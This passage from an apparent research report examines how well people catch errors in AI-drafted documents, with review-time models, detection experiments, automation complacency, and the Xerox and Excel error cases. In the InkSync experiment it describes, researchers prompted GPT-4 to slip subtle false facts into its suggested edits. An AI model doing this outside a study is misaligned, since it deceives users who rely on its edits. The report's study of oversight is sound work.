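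In the experiment, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without making any errors of its own. A threshold of 4.5% requires only about 67 clean audits, so a company with these costs could have stopped reviewing that model's briefs.

### Review time limits the time saved

However good the assistant is, the job takes at least as long as requesting the draft, waiting for it and checking it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, provides figures for this limit. Across 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do each one themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster than the experts.

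If an expert reviews every output and never has to fix anything, the job takes 113.5 minutes, 3.6 times as fast as working alone. Even an instant draft would raise the speedup only to 3.7. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's only 39% of the time, and if the expert redoes the rest from scratch, the speedup falls to 1.12. For the older GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.87, so the expert would be faster working alone. These estimates use grading time in place of review time and assume that the expert finds every problem.

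Records of experts using AI on these tasks fall within the same range. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) found that experts using AI took about 23% less time than those working without it, a speedup of about 1.3. Their time with AI includes prompting, review and correction.

Longer documents also take longer to review. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) counts standard reports among the tasks where an assistant can do the writing but human review still grows in proportion to the amount of work. If a team's output grows faster than its reviewing hours, each document gets less review time. A team with 40 reviewing hours a week can give 20 reports two hours each, but if an assistant helps it write 60 reports, each gets 40 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched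 less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) argue in *Queue & AI* that cutting back on checking can even be rational. They derive a threshold and a logarithmic rule much like Lijo's, but they put a higher value on an hour of the reviewer's time when other work is waiting. In one of their calculations, a larger share of risky drafts lengthened the queue and raised the threshold for checking from an error risk of 11% to 33%, so the reviewer passed drafts with a 30% risk unread. They mention end-of-quarter reporting as a time when work is busier and riskier than usual.

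### Documents with several errors

Lijo's model allows at most one error per draft, while a long report may contain several. If the reviewer finds each error independently, the formula for checking time still works with q replaced by the expected number of errors. But κ would also be higher, because there is more text to search.

Proofreading models allow for several errors in a document. In *Stopping rules for proofreading*, Ferguson and Hardwick (1989) weigh the effort of each reading against the harm from each missed error to work out when to stop reading. Suppose a report contains an average of three errors, each reading takes an hour and finds half of those left, and each missed error wastes ten hours. A fourth reading would find 0.19 errors on average and save 112 minutes, so it is worth an hour. A fifth would save only 56 minutes, so the reader should stop after four.

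A reviewer who checks only some of the figures also has to judge how much a clean result means. If 3 of the 300 figures are wrong and the controller checks 30 at random, the chance of missing all three is 73%. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, show that passing a check of the same size is weaker evidence in a longer document. They assume that half of all documents are reliable and the other half contain two false claims each. A document with ten claims that passes a check of five has an 82% chance of being reliable. For a document with 80 claims, the same check gives a 53% chance, barely above the 50% before the check. The reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims to bring the chance to at least 80%.

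### Errors that are hard to find

The exponential formula describes a reviewer who looks in random places and may look at the same place twice. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to compare one figure with its source, or 100 minutes for all 300. A reviewer who picks figures at random, without tracking which ones are done, has a 63% chance of finding a given error in 100 minutes. A reviewer who works down the list will find it if each comparison is accurate. The formula therefore suits reading for plausibility better than a complete comparison with sources.

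The logarithmic rule failed when Lijo tried other detection curves. But over-trust never made review slower or better, and a proof shows that this holds for any detection curve.

A more serious problem is that some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a document has 90 easy errors, of which a reader catches 95%, and ten hard ones, of which the reader catches 45%. The average detection rate is 90%, so a model that treats all errors alike predicts that one error will remain after two readings. The correct expected number is 3.25, nearly all of them hard errors. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, calculated that such a model could underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of 22 after four readings. Altered figures that still fit their sentences are likely to be among the hard errors. Bartolucci and Vivo also allow for errors that no amount of review will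 find, so more time eventually stops helping.

Hard errors also make it difficult to estimate q from a team's own reviews. The mathematician George Pólya proposed using two proofreaders to estimate the total number of errors. If they find *a* and *b* errors, with *n* in common, the total is about ab/n. For example, if one finds 12 and the other 10, with 8 in common, the estimate is 15. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, justifies the formula for readers who have a fixed chance of detecting each error. If both readers tend to miss the same hard errors, the estimate will be too low.

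The model also keeps κ the same however rare errors become, although people are worse at finding rare errors, as the next section describes.

### Unknown stakes

Few companies know how much they lose to an escaped error, but the best checking time doesn't depend on it very strongly. At an error rate of 10%, if the loss rises from 600 minutes to 6,000, the best checking time goes from 12 minutes to 24. A rough guess is therefore good enough for planning a review, as long as it isn't far too low. With a loss of 60 minutes, the threshold for checking is 10%, so the best checking time at that error rate is zero.

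The number of clean audits needed before dropping review is much more sensitive, because it rises almost in proportion to the time lost per escaped error. At 6,000 minutes per escaped error, it is 3,588 instead of 352. A single estimate of the time lost also can't cover a whole report, since some errors would waste far more time than others.

### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's reviewer counts the full 600 minutes, even if they fall on other people, but a real controller may count only their own. If only 60 of those minutes fall on the controller, the controller's threshold is 10%, and checking drafts with a 10% error rate is not worth the effort to them. The company then receives errors in 10% of drafts instead of 0.85%. To an outside observer, this looks the same as over-trust, even though the controller knows the error rate exactly.

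*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict using a model where workers decide whether to use AI and how hard to verify its output. In the model, workers who are poor at verification may rationally hand over the task and check too little, which leaves the employer worse off than before AI. A small difference in skill can determine whether a worker verifies the output at all.

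Paying reviewers for accurate documents becomes less effective as the assistant improves. If the assistant makes an error in one draft in ten, careful checking affects a reviewer's results fairly often. If it makes an error in one draft in 1,000, checking matters a hundredth as often, so a bonus for each correct document would have to be 100 times as large to give the same incentive. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found a version of this problem earlier. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they concluded that a company might even prefer a less reliable assistant because it keeps people engaged.

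This matters mainly when the employer wants more checking than the reviewer would choose to do. If errors become rarer and nothing else changes, it makes sense to check less.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the assistant makes. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to look only for the planted ones. In a financial report, someone would also have to check that every planted error had been removed before publication.

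## How well people checked documents before AI assistants

Researchers have measured for decades how well people check things, in experiments with typed data, spreadsheets, X-ray images and flight simulators. Nobody in these experiments had an AI assistant, so the results show how hard checking is without one.

### Comparing numbers by eye

Shafto's proofreaders, who had only the finished text, corrected 39% of the errors of meaning. Having a source to compare with helps surprisingly little when people compare by eye. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of copying data from paper sheets into a computer. One group typed the data once. Another typed it once and then checked the entries against the paper. The third typed everything twice, and software flagged entries that didn't match. After training, each student entered 30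 sheets.

Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Software that flagged only values that were blank or outside the permitted range would have missed nearly all of the errors.

Double entry works because a computer, rather than a person, compares the two versions. Suppose a typist gets one entry in 200 wrong, at random. Both attempts at the same entry will be wrong about once in 40,000 entries, and the software will still flag a mismatch unless the two errors are identical.

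A controller who compares 300 figures by eye is working as the visual checkers did. Software that compares the old and new versions automates the comparison, which is what made double entry accurate. However, the students had less at stake than a controller and were checking their own typing, so the accuracy gap between the two methods could be smaller in an office.

### Inspecting spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are closer to financial reports, and the researcher Raymond Panko has studied their errors since the 1990s. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes an experiment with errors that people had made by accident. Each participant inspected one spreadsheet and, for each error they found, noted the cell, described the error and proposed a correction. Participants found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. They found 69% of errors of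 execution, such as typing a wrong number, and 48% of mistakes in working out what to calculate.

The overall detection rate is similar to what earlier studies found with planted errors. At least in spreadsheets, then, planting an error doesn't seem to make it much easier or harder to find. That is reassuring for research on AI-edited documents, which relies heavily on planted errors.

In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Panko reports that people inspecting alone consistently catch 50% to 60% of errors, while teams can catch 80%. Almost all of the gain comes from the kinds of error that individuals find hardest. The members of a three-person team that catches only 80% must be missing many of the same errors, because three people who each found 55% independently would find 91% between them, and two would find about 80%.

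The 80% figure comes from a group slowly going through a spreadsheet cell by cell. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) calls this method exhausting and expensive, and says that no other method had proved effective at reducing errors. Panko also recommends limiting each inspection to about two hours and about 200 lines of code, as in software inspection, because people find fewer errors when they go faster.

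Even at these detection rates, reviewers will often miss errors in a long document. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), a study of genetics spreadsheets, cites business research that found errors in 0.9% to 1.9% of formula cells. A spreadsheet with 300 formulas would then contain roughly three to six errors. If it has three, a lone inspector will find them all only about 18% of the time, and a team about half of the time.

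The 2010 experiment also tested two programs that scan spreadsheets for signs of error. They had 970 opportunities to flag one of the 97 errors and caught almost none. The few they caught tended to be the kinds that people also found more easily, so the programs didn't make up for human weaknesses. They had no correct version to compare with, so they could only check whether the spreadsheet looked plausible. Double entry succeeded because its software had two versions to compare.

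### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search cluttered images for a target, such as a tool among overlapping photographs of other objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A document with three altered figures among 300 also has a target prevalence of 1%.

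The effect partly offsets the benefit of a better assistant. Suppose an assistant's error rate falls from 50% of drafts to 1%, and reviewers miss errors at the same rates as these searchers. Missed errors would fall from 35 per 1,000 drafts to 3. That is a large improvement, but it is only about a twelvefold drop, compared with a fiftyfold drop in the errors the assistant makes.

When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. Researchers call the second change a stricter criterion, and distinguish it from a change in sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from everything else. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while sensitivity did not reliably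 change. A reviewer who has seen 50 clean reports can presumably still recognise a wrong figure, but is more likely to let a doubtful one pass.

The effect has replicated many times, but its size is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found that studies with less precise results reported larger effects, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. They also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the necessary data were missing. The criterion shifted more in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. A controller rarely gets such feedback, so these experiments may overstate how much the criterion shifts in an office.

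Some researchers have argued that the misses happen mostly because people press the wrong key. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools among other objects in images, and let half of them press a key to take back their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. With the key, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically significant increase. People had often noticed the tool just after answering "no" out of habit.

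But in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers, as document reviewers can by turning back a page, did not eliminate the effect.

Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half of the added images showed cancer, but cancers made up only about 1% of everything the radiologists read. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read just the 100 added images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in normal work.

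The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than rarity. Still, they missed more when they believed the patients were real, even though they had more reason to be careful then. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained airport staff also miss rare targets.

People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. Mitroff and a colleague analysed data from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, someone checking a document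 could keep noticing clumsy phrasing that appears on every page but miss a rare changed figure.

### Planting targets to keep people alert

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that didn't remove it: making people wait before answering, filming them, showing them half of the image at a time, and using eye trackers to point out areas they hadn't looked at. Using two searchers has produced mixed results.

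Adding extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, and told them after each one that it had contained a T. Others received a block of 50 extra images, half with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the extra images. Many countries require airports to use a similar system, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

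The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and the benefit was greater for whichever letter the researchers planted more often. This matters for Yin and colleagues' proposal to plant errors and pay reviewers for finding them. If the planted errors were altered figures, reviewers would probably get better at spotting altered figures, but there is little reason to expect them to get better at spotting omissions.

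*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that a related method, short bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. A false alarm at an airport holds up the queue, but a financial controller who doubts a correct figure loses only the time it takes to look it up.

### Watching a system that is usually right

People also check less carefully when they have other work to do and a machine seems to be handling the checking. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested this on 24 adults using a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers told them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

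The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. For half of one group, the software always caught 14 of the 16, and for the other half it always caught nine. For the other group, it alternated between catching 14 and catching nine every ten minutes.

At first, the groups were about equally good at catching the faults that the software missed. After the first ten minutes, the people whose software had constant reliability did significantly worse for the rest of the experiment. The people whose software changed in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

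People grew inattentive whether the software consistently caught 14 faults or nine, and the level made no significant difference. Software that caught nine missed almost half of the faults. This suggests that an assistant doesn't have to be excellent for its users to relax, as long as it performs about the same every time.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same pattern in a study with 40 people, and added a condition in which watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught the faults very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. They were evidently able to do the job, but did it badly when they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

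A controller who corrects the wording, judges the tone and checks the figures in a single reading faces a similar competition between tasks. Checking the figures in a separate reading would remove that competition, although nobody in these experiments was reading a document.

The faults were also far more frequent than a good assistant's errors are likely to be. Even the more reliable software missed two faults every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency might limit performance even with 99% reliable software, but they did not test this.

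A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, supports the general finding. It reports complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If that is right, telling a finance team to be careful with the assistant's output will not help much.

### Xerox scanners that swapped digits

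Ordinary software changed people's documents well before AI assistants did. For about eight years, some Xerox office scanners changed digits in the documents they scanned. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how the fault was discovered in July 2013, when a scanned construction plan listed one room's area as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room next to it as 14.

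The cause was a method that made files smaller. The scanner cut each page into small patches and grouped the ones that looked alike. It stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If it put a small 6 in the same group as an 8, the scan showed an 8 in both places. A safer version of the method also stores the differences between the patches so software can restore each one, but the Xerox machines apparently skipped that step.

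The errors were hard to see because the wrong digit was a sharp copy of a real digit from the same page, without the blur that usually warns readers of a bad photocopy. People noticed the errors that Kriesel describes because the numbers were inconsistent. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, and somebody noticed because the numbers should have been in ascending order.

Xerox's support staff had not heard of the problem when Kriesel reported it, although some of the company's 300-page manuals warned that characters could change. Xerox then advised customers to use the factory settings, but Kriesel reproduced the fault with those too. Nineteen days after the discovery, on August 12, Xerox confirmed a bug that could affect every setting. Page2Pixel's *When copiers aren't copying as they should…* (2013) quotes the company's statement, which credits Kriesel with uncovering the problem.

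That month Xerox began releasing corrected software for hundreds of thousands of machines, but it couldn't fix documents people had already scanned. Kriesel points out that nobody can tell from such a scan what was on the original paper, so a company that had thrown the paper away could not check its records. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned the image format involved from use in archives.

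### Excel and the names of genes

Scientists have published errors that Excel introduced into their data, even though these errors were easier to see. Excel treats some gene names as dates, so if a researcher types or pastes SEPT2, the name of a human gene, Excel automatically changes it to "2-Sep". It can also convert an identifier such as 2310009E13 to a very large number and shorten it to 2.31E+19.

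Scientists first reported in 2004 that Excel was converting gene names into dates and numbers. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, used a program to search the Excel files published with papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, then opened the suspect files to confirm the errors. Of 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. Some of the errors had therefore been in print for about a decade.

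In several files the wrong names were in the first few lines, so Ziemann and colleagues concluded that nobody had reviewed those files properly. A date in a list of genes should stand out to any geneticist. Most likely, authors, reviewers and editors read the paper but did not check the attached files. In 166 of the files, readers had no other information from which to work out the original names.

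The errors continued after they were publicized. The journal that printed the 2004 warning later published papers with the same error, at a rate of 13.8%. Abeysooriya and colleagues searched papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9%. The rate was 30.1% in the first year and 31.4% in the last. The overall rate was higher than in the earlier study partly because they searched a wider range of journals and also looked for the five-digit numbers that spreadsheets use to store dates internally.

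The committee that names human genes eventually changed the affected names, so SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. Even so, *Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool for repairing gene names, found date errors in 28 of 81 files published in June 2022.

A researcher can find these errors in seconds by sorting the column, which moves the dates to the top. The errors lasted because few people checked for them and Excel kept introducing them. Xerox removed the cause of its fault within weeks of confirming it, while genetics journals relied on thousands of authors to be careful.

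### What carries over to AI-edited documents

Once someone knows how Excel converts gene names to dates, they can write a short program to find every date in a list of genes. An AI assistant's changes follow no such rule. It may change 41.8 to 48.1 in one report and drop a sentence from the next, so a search for known faults will miss most of its changes. A Xerox owner who threw away the paper original had nothing to compare the scan with, but a controller who still has the earlier draft can use a redline to find the changes instead of comparing the versions by eye, which Barchard and Pace's students did badly.

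The detection rates are harder to apply to ordinary review. Panko's inspectors knew they were looking for errors and had no other task. A controller reading a report to approve it may not expect wrong figures, so 56% is probably too high for that kind of reading. A controller who knows the business well could do better by noticing figures that don't fit together, much as the room sizes revealed the Xerox fault.

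The search experiments are less like office work such as reading a quarterly report. Fleck and Mitroff's participants judged 1,400 images in about 80 minutes, usually in less than three seconds each, and some of their misses came from pressing the same key over and over. The radiologists were doing their normal job when they missed 30% of the cancers, so their results are a better reason to expect that reviewers will miss more errors as assistants improve.

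AI-edited documents may also be harder to check than the documents in these studies, because an assistant's prose is just as polished when the figures are wrong. A colleague who copies figures carelessly may also leave typing errors and crooked columns, which give the reviewer a reason to look more closely.

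## Experiments on whether people catch errors in AI drafts and edits

The InkSync experiment described earlier comes closest to testing whether people catch errors in an assistant's edits, though it is an early result from 2023 with only 35 participants. They kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits without help and 43.5% with it, and a separate audit raised the share kept out or marked to 73%. How far these rates apply to a financial report depends partly on how the researchers produced the errors and what they asked people to do.

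### Accepting and rejecting suggested edits

Each participant had five minutes to customise an email from a fictional travel agency for a particular customer, such as a parent with two young children. They asked the assistant for ideas in a chat panel, and its suggestions appeared in the email, with colours marking deletions and additions. Participants accepted or dismissed each suggestion.

The researchers wrote two sets of instructions for GPT-4 and alternated between them. One set was normal. In the other, they told the model to work subtle factual errors into its suggestions and gave it examples of serious errors. They chose trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia because they wanted places that American office workers would not know well. A web search could expose the errors, which included false claims about where a dish came from.

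In the first email, participants received an average of 3.0 inaccurate edits and accepted 2.3 of them. In the second, the editor warned them about edits that added new information, and a button suggested web searches for checking it. They received an average of 3.1 inaccurate edits and still accepted 1.7, about 26% fewer than in the first email. The introduction to *Beyond the Chat* gives the reduction as 44%, but that figure is the share of inaccurate edits that participants did not accept in the second email.

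People spent an average of 44 seconds on each verification. At that rate, checking all 6.2 suggested edits would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes, leaving almost no time to write the email. The time limit probably explains some of the errors they accepted. A controller has more than five minutes, but checking 300 figures at 44 seconds each would take 3 hours and 40 minutes.

The order of the tasks is a more serious weakness. Everyone wrote the first email without help and the second with it. By the second email, participants could already have discovered that the assistant made things up, which alone could have made them more careful. If half had started with help, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of experience. The sample was also barely large enough. When the researchers repeated the analysis with smaller random groups, they needed at least 28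 participants to find a significant difference.

In the third task, participants audited an email that someone had edited in one of the first two. The screen highlighted all the text that came from the assistant, with new information in yellow, and participants had five minutes to verify it. If editing with help keeps out 43.5% of the errors, and editing and auditing together deal with 73%, the audit finds roughly half of the errors that editing let through:

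(73 − 43.5) / (100 − 43.5) ≈ 0.52

This is only an estimate, because the researchers picked emails with at least five of the assistant's edits for the audit. Still, it is close to the 56% of errors that Panko's inspectors found in spreadsheets. The auditors had an easier job in some ways, because they had no writing to do, the screen showed them where to look, and the documents in the study were only 100 to 400 words long.

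The audit did get people to check more. The 35 participants started only about 74 verifications between them while editing (35 × 2.1), but the researchers recorded more than 500 in total, so most of the checking apparently happened when the instructions required it.

People also let through errors that nobody had planted. In an earlier experiment with the same editor, 52 participants wrote similar emails with GPT-4 working normally or with no AI. At least 12% of the 192 finished emails contained a major factual error. One recommended swimming at Iguazu Falls, where swimming isn't allowed. The rate was 14.8% when participants could ask the assistant for content and 6% when they couldn't. The true rates may be higher, since the researchers reviewed only the passages that GPT-4 had flagged as possible errors. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so these rates are better evidence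 of what people accept than of how often current assistants make errors.

InkSync's users had one advantage over the controller, because they saw each error as a separate suggestion that they could refuse, whereas the controller receives a finished report with 48.1 already in it. But InkSync's errors were inserted claims about distant countries, which participants had to search the web to check. The controller can check the revenue figure against the old draft.

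### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

Rejecting some of an assistant's suggestions protects a document only if the rejected ones tend to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how well people tell an AI's wrong suggestions from its right ones, although their participants answered questions and did not review documents. The questions included general knowledge, science, logic puzzles and comprehension of long texts. For each question, the model GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and participants then gave their own answer. The 46 participants had experience evaluating AI and could search the web.

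The researchers focused on 122 questions where the model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Participants adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

People adopted the model's suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, a difference too small to be of much use. The model was right on 46 questions (38%) and wrong on 76. At these rates, people would adopt about 35 correct suggestions (46 × 0.77) and about 46 wrong ones (76 × 0.61), so 43% of the suggestions they followed would be correct. If they had accepted every suggestion without any reading, searching or thinking, 38% would have been correct.

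On the questions the model got wrong, people who saw its suggestions answered 24.6% correctly, while a separate group working without suggestions answered 19.3% correctly. That difference could be due to chance. These were hard questions that most people would have got wrong anyway, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model misled people 61% of the time. When the model was right, its suggestions clearly helped, raising people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%.

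Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were still right only 28.9% of the time, because they had to find the correct answer themselves. The controller's draft, by contrast, contained the correct revenue before the assistant edited it. Accepting 48.1 therefore makes the report worse than it was, but a controller who rejects it can find the correct figure in the old draft.

Xu and colleagues also examined individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by directing people to one passage in a long text. Suggestions did harm on tedious questions that a careful person could have solved alone, because people could avoid the work by accepting a ready answer. Comparing 300 figures with a ledger is similarly tedious. People also tended to settle on the first of the two suggestions, even when the second was correct.

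### Making reviewers stop and think

Some software designers try to prevent this with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps people must complete before continuing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists can serve the same purpose. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two forcing functions on 214 people reviewing AI drafts.

The participants worked through five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and reorganising the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, they saw the source material, the AI's step-by-step plan and the draft it had written from that plan. The researchers prepared the plans and drafts beforehand with GPT-4o, so everyone reviewed the same ones. In three of the tasks, they planted an error in the plan that carried over into the draft. One plan contained a wrong step, another left out a necessary step, and the third included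 irrelevant steps.

People then reviewed the draft in one of four ways:

- The control group (60 people) clicked a button to proceed.
- The "assumptions" group (45) chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted in it.
- The "what if" group (50) chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group (59) answered both questions.

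Afterwards everyone wrote comments on the draft, with the chance of a bonus for good ones. The researchers used these comments to measure over-reliance.

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group, and the paper's abstract presents that group's question as the most effective. However, the assumptions group's rate differed significantly only from that of the "what if" group. None of the three groups that answered questions differed significantly from the control group, which only clicked a button.

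The paper also contradicts itself about which group judged the drafts most accurately. The main results put the assumptions group first, but an analysis in the appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks puts it last, at 33% accuracy compared with 52% for the control group.

A coding mistake may be the reason. The appendix reverses the main text's order of all four groups. It also shows people being more accurate on the drafts with errors, while the main text shows them being less accurate. Both reversals would occur if the adjusted analysis had predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones. The assumptions group would then have been wrong 33% of the time and the control group 52%, a sizeable benefit. But the appendix also gives two conflicting tests of that gap, one significant (p = 0.002) and one not (p = 0.33). Until the researchers resolve these discrepancies, the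 experiment is weak evidence either way.

Their interviews with 12 other people are more informative about how reviewers behave. Seven looked at the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. The forcing questions often got people to go back to it, including some who had hardly looked at it before. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When the software asked for an assumption, this person returned to the plan and noticed that one step relied on information missing from the source. If the questions help, it may be because they get people to compare the AI's work with the source, in which case it might be simpler to ask for that comparison directly.

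People's opinions were a poor guide to which version worked. Participants in the large experiment rated the version that combined both questions as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. A finance team that asked its reviewers which tool they found useful could easily choose one that doesn't help them catch more errors.

### Polished prose and missed flaws

The previous section suggested that polished prose might make errors harder to notice. Atlassian, which sells software for office teams, tested this in an experiment. Its published account leaves out details that a research paper would normally include.

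In the experiment, 903 office workers each reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT support desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It described a new self-help website but no way of getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of by the number of support requests. Some workers read a rough version, while others read one that AI had polished by correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language.

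Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely than reviewers of the rough version to point out the first flaw, and 15% less likely to point out the second. These are relative differences, and Atlassian does not report the underlying rates, so a company can't use the results to estimate how often reviewers catch flaws. If 50% of reviewers of the rough version pointed out the first flaw, then 39% of reviewers of the polished version did. If only 20% did with the rough version, then about 16% did with the polished one.

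The reviewers missed more errors in the polished version even though they spent 62% more time on it. In terms of the mathematical model described earlier, polishing increased κ, the time it takes to find an error. A company that polishes a report before review may therefore need to allow more time for the review, although the report looks closer to finished.

Some reviewers may have noticed a flaw but kept quiet because they thought it was too late to raise it. People were 2.5 times as likely to consider the polished draft highly finalised, and 18% less willing to give feedback on it. Atlassian used a language model to sort people's written answers, and this method could not detect doubts they chose not to mention. The result may therefore count these reviewers with those who missed the flaw.

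A third group read the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback. The share who thought it was nearly final dropped from 37% to 21%, and people were as willing to criticise it as the rough version. Atlassian credits the label, but this group saw both the label and the request, so either could have caused the change.

Polishing made no meaningful difference to managers or to people aged 46 and over. This is mildly encouraging, since the person who signs a financial report is usually experienced. But experience particularly helps people find flaws like these. Anyone who has launched an internal website has probably learned that employees won't visit it unless they are told about it. A controller's experience provides no similar reason to doubt a believable revenue figure.

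### Why reviewers can't rely on remembering the original

Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington, found in an experiment that reading an incorrect AI summary can change what people remember about the original. A controller who wrote the first draft therefore may not recognise a changed figure from memory.

People who read or hear something false about an event they witnessed often report the false version later, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, an Italian article about the study, says the researchers modelled their work on a well-known 1978 experiment.

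Researchers showed 328 American adults a 25-second animation in which a red car turned right at a junction and hit a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. One or two days later, participants read a 21-sentence ChatGPT summary of the video. The researchers had edited it so that one group read about the sign they had seen and another group read about the wrong sign. Everyone then answered questions about the video itself.

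People who read the correct summary named the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read the incorrect summary, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026).

The participants still remembered the video. They answered an average of 91.4% of 11 questions about minor details correctly, according to Хусаинов (2026), *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a detailed account in Russian. They also did not skim the summary. According to volny.centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, a Czech article, it appeared one sentence at a time, and they had to wait at least a second before moving on.

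Telling people that AI had written the summary, rather than a professional transcriber, made no significant difference to what they remembered. Of those who read about the wrong sign, 46.3% of people told it was AI and 43.4% of people told it was a transcriber still remembered the right one. The researchers also found no significant link between memory and how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect, but a label saying "edited by AI" would probably not protect a reviewer's memory.

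This is a problem for plausibility reading, because the controller has to read the new version to look for errors, and reading it may change their memory of the draft. After reading "revenue was 48.1 million", the controller may sincerely remember 48.1 as the figure in the draft. In that case, the figure's familiarity is no evidence that it is correct.

Both groups read something about the sign, so the results don't show how many people would have remembered it without a summary. Some may never have noticed the sign and taken it from the text, while others may have noticed it but lost the memory. A reviewer in either situation couldn't catch the error from memory.

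The effect is probably weaker for figures that people know well. Participants saw the road sign for a few seconds, whereas a controller may have worked with the revenue figure for weeks. But a controller who firmly remembers the ten most important figures would still have 290 others to check. According to the Czech article, later information influences a memory more as time passes, so someone who reviews an edit within minutes of finishing the draft should be safer than someone who returns to it after two days.

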